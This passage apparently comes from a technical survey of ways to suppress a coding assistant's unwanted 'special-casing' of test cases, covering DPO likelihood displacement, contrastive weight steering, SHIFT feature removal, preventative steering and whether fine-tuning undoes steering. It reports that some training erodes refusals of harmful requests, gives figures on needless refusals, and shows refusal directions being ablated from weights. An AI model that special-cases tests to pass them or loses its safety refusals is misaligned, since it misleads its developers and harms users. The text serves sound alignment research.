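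Pal and colleagues (2024) connected this problem to pairs of nearly identical answers. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they observed that DPO can become less accurate when the two answers differ by only a few edits. They added a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answer's probability high.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. In one experiment, they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

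A small example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each token by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. Suppose these vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes", where the first number represents agreement. Training on the pair moves the activation along the difference between the preferred and the rejected token:

$$(-2, 0) - (-3, 1) = (1, -1).$$

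This points towards agreement, because "No" is the milder denial. Adding it to the activation changes the scores by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, in that order, they become about 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The score of "No" relative to "Never" has risen by 2, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the final activations from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity is

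$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

and higher values predict more displacement. If $H^+ = (4, 0)$, a rejected answer with $H^- = (0, 4)$ gives a score of −16, while a very similar one with $H^- = (4, 1)$ gives 0. Longer rejected answers also tend to raise the score, since the activations of different answers nearly always have positive dot products.

To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the preferred answers lost. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as the cause, did not predict the loss. This result doesn't rule out edit distance as a cause when the pairs are minimal edits, because general preference datasets mostly pair separately written answers and may contain few near-copies.

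Displacement can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had two models answer harmful requests twice, marked the better answer in each pair as preferred, favouring refusals, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

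Near-identical pairs are good for finding a direction for special-casing, but in preference training their shared content makes $H^+$ and $H^-$ similar, which raises the score. Filtering out high-scoring pairs could therefore discard the ones that best isolate the behaviour.

Alternatively, the developer can add an imitation term, $-\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, to the loss. In the example with the three probabilities, this term rises by 0.69 as the repair's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3. That outweighs the drop of 0.63 in the DPO loss, so the change now increases the total loss. An added imitation term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. In either case, the developer should track the repair's probability during training, because the gap can grow whether that probability rises or falls.

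### Subtracting the weights of two trained copies

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger described in 2025, applies subtraction to the model's weights. The developer trains one copy of the model on the intended behaviour and another on the unwanted one. If $\theta_0$ contains the original weights and $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ the weights of the two copies, the edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

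where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Changes that both copies make, such as adapting to the format of the examples, cancel at least roughly.

Weight changes and activation changes are closely related. In a linear layer that computes $Wh$, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ adds $(\Delta W)h$ to the output, while shifting the activation by $\Delta h$ adds $W\Delta h$. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a similar relationship for small changes in the more complicated layers of current models. They also trained input-dependent activation shifts, which came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the average accuracy of full fine-tuning with only 0.04% as many trained parameters.

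Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, combine weight subtraction with feature selection. Their goal is a model that refuses harmful requests in a given category but still answers harmless ones. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request followed by the opening of a refusal, then on the same request followed by the opening of a compliant answer. For each output channel of the multi-layer perceptrons, estimate from gradients how much the next-token probabilities in the first run would change if the channel took its value from the second.
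2. Keep the 15% or 20% of channels with the largest effects. Their weights make up less than 5% of the model.
3. Train one copy on refusals and one on compliant answers, changing only the selected weights, and add the difference to the original model.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused. The original model refused about 1% of harmless requests.

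| Category | Original, harmful only | All channels | Selected channels | Channels with the smallest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 |
| Hate | 61.8 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 |
| Health | 12.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 |
| Sexual | 8.4 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 |

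For crime, selecting channels removed most of the needless refusals with little loss. The benefits were much smaller in the other categories, and for sexual content, using the selected channels produced almost twice as many needless refusals as using all channels. A run-time method that steers only when a classifier flags the request did about as well on crime, with 81.8% and 1.8%.

Kasliwal and colleagues use the last column to argue that their selection finds the channels that matter. On Llama, the selected channels raised harmful refusals by an average of about 20 points more than the least important channels did. On Gemma 3 4B, the average difference was less than 4 points. They tuned the strength $\alpha$ for the selected channels and used the same value for both sets, so a higher value for the least important channels might have narrowed the difference. All results come from a single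 random seed.

Both copies train only on harmful requests, so their training data has no examples that separate refusing harmful requests from refusing in general. Kasliwal and colleagues instead limit needless refusals through their choice of $\alpha$. A developer who subtracts a special-casing copy from a repair copy would face the same problem with the festival function, where an exception for 1900 is correct. The edited model might refuse to write legitimate exceptions, so these belong in the test set and perhaps in the training data of both copies.

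### Removing features by hand

Selected features can also correct a classifier whose training labels fit both the intended and the unwanted rule. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced a method for this case, called SHIFT, and tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone.

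Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and looked for the SAE features that affected its answers. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each feature were set to zero, and this produced 67 features. The method selects features by their effect rather than by how well they separate the classes, so it should leave out those that respond to gender but don't influence the answer. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the tokens the feature affected, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Marks and colleagues set those 55 to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

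The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, which would be 50% by chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
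| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The method needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The person who read the features supplied the information that gender was irrelevant. Neurons could not replace SAE features because the researchers found almost no neurons interpretable.

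*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the test is too easy because features that respond to particular words would be enough to succeed. Gender in a biography is mostly visible in words such as "she" and "his", so deleting those words before training might work as well as using an SAE. Special-casing is not marked by particular words in this way, and a feature for the number 1900 could be active in both a special case and a comment on a repair. Still, the experiment shows that a person can identify and remove an unwanted signal without disambiguating labels, at least when its features are easy to read.

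Other researchers have since used the same biographies to test variations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with one specialised for the subject and reported a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reached accuracies comparable to SHIFT's on three language models with fewer features and less computing time. Neither result resolves the objection, because the task is the same.

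### Steering during training

Suppose the developer wants to fine-tune the assistant on a large set of coding transcripts, some of which contain special cases that nobody has found. The developer can screen the data with a direction from contrastive examples. To do this, the developer projects each transcript's average activation onto the direction and removes or inspects the transcripts with the highest values.

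Another option is preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 together with persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite. Preventative steering adds this vector to the activations while the model trains on questionable data, and leaves it out afterwards. Pushing the model towards the unwanted trait during training can remove the need for the model to learn it.

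To see why, let $p$ be the model's own projection onto the trait direction and $\varepsilon$ the amount that steering adds. Suppose the training data fit best when the total is 5, so that the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + \varepsilon - 5)^2.$$

Training moves $p$ to $5 - \varepsilon$. Without steering ($\varepsilon = 0$), a model that starts at 0 ends at 5. With $\varepsilon = 5$, that model stays at 0, and a model that starts with the trait at 5 drops to 0. With $\varepsilon = 7$, both models end at −2.

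*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions. A language model then scored the trained model's answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were. After training on the most extreme data, the average score was 91.7 without a defence and 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder data, steering reduced the average from 34.3 to 1.3. Random vectors of the same length and a persona vector for sycophancy gave almost no protection.

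Grant and colleagues also compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which places a request for the unwanted trait before each training example and omits it later. The two defences were about equally effective on a model that started without the trait. On a model that already had it strongly, further training on the extreme data with preventative steering left the score 61.0 points lower than the same training without a defence. With inoculation prompting, using three alternating prompts, the difference was only 0.7 points.

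The gradient measurements partly support the one-number example. Without a defence, training pushed the activations further along the trait direction, and preventative steering reversed the push. But steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed the part of the gradient along that direction, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

Preventative steering also suppressed a harmless habit that always accompanied the trait. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether the model could learn the capitals without the malice. Without a defence, 99.4% of its text was in capitals. Steering reduced this to 50.8% and the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, and stronger steering blocked both almost completely. A coding assistant could likewise fail to learn a useful technique that appears mainly in transcripts with special cases.

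### Training on the activations themselves

The training objective can also use activations directly, but optimising a model against a detector can weaken the detector. Clark combines activations in the objective with constraints on the model's output. He trains a small weight modification with two settings, +1 and −1, one of which should make the model more honest and the other less honest.

For each pair of honest and dishonest instructions, let $d$ be the difference between the two activations in the original model. Let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in this difference at the two settings. The central quantity in the loss is

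$$\cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d).$$

Training minimises a factor that is −1 when the two settings move the activations in exactly opposite directions along $d$, and 1 when both move them the same way. Another factor discourages changes outside a chosen subspace. One constraint on the output limits how far the next-token probabilities move, and another requires the two settings to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions.

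Clark scored the result on moral dilemmas using Steering F1, which rewards changing answers about honesty in the intended direction and penalises changing them in the wrong direction or changing answers to unrelated control questions. On Gemma-3-1B, the trained modification scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for prompts written by another language model, 4.5 for simple prompts and 0 for activation addition. It beat simple prompting by changing more answers rather than by choosing them better, since both methods changed a larger share of the control answers than of the answers about honesty. In a separate comparison of variants on the same model, the full method scored 21.4. Removing the limit on token probabilities lowered the score to 5.2, so the activation objective needed that limit.

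Results on other models were uneven. With default settings, the method scored 38.7 on the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5.5 on the 4-billion-parameter one, though it beat simple prompting on both. After a search over settings, it reached 43.9 on Gemma 3 12B but at most 9.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. Clark also trained for five other values, such as ambition and friendliness, and the method had the highest average on four of them. On three of those four, its lead over the better kind of prompting was smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

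### Does later fine-tuning undo the change?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after they have changed its behaviour, and users of open models do the same. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering that is built into the weights survives this. To remove a direction permanently, they change each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

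$$W' = W - dd^\top W,$$

where $d$ is a unit vector. If a layer would have added $Wz$ to the residual stream, it now adds the same vector without its component along $d$. In the toy model with $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, removing this component from the whole activation turns both the special-casing activation (7, 2, 5) and the repair activation (4, 2, 1) into (2.08, 2, −1.56). The two differed only along $d$, so they become identical. Using a plus sign instead strengthens whatever the layer already writes along $d$.

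Glass and colleagues removed or weakened a refusal direction in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In separate copies of the same models, they strengthened a direction for short answers. They then fine-tuned all of them in two ordinary ways: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates answers, and reinforcement learning, where a second model scores its answers.

| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
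|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the effect on refusals, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained a refusal. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning is safer in general.

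Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights in any run, even when the model refused as often as it had before steering. The models must have regained refusal in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls refusal, so applying the same steering again might not help, but they did not test this.

They attribute the difference between refusals and short answers to the training data, which contained some refusals but few examples that specifically encouraged long answers. The averages fit this explanation, but the individual models fit it less well. Supervised fine-tuning fully restored the original answer length in SOLAR-10.7B and undid 71% of the shortening in Qwen3-14B. Varying the number of opposing examples would test the explanation directly.

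If special-casing behaves like refusal, a few special cases in later training data could bring it back while the weight edit still appears intact. The developer would have to repeat the behavioural tests, including those with hidden years such as 2100, after each round of fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues did not compare built-in steering with models trained to behave the same way, so it is unknown whether preference training on contrastive pairs would last longer than built-in steering.
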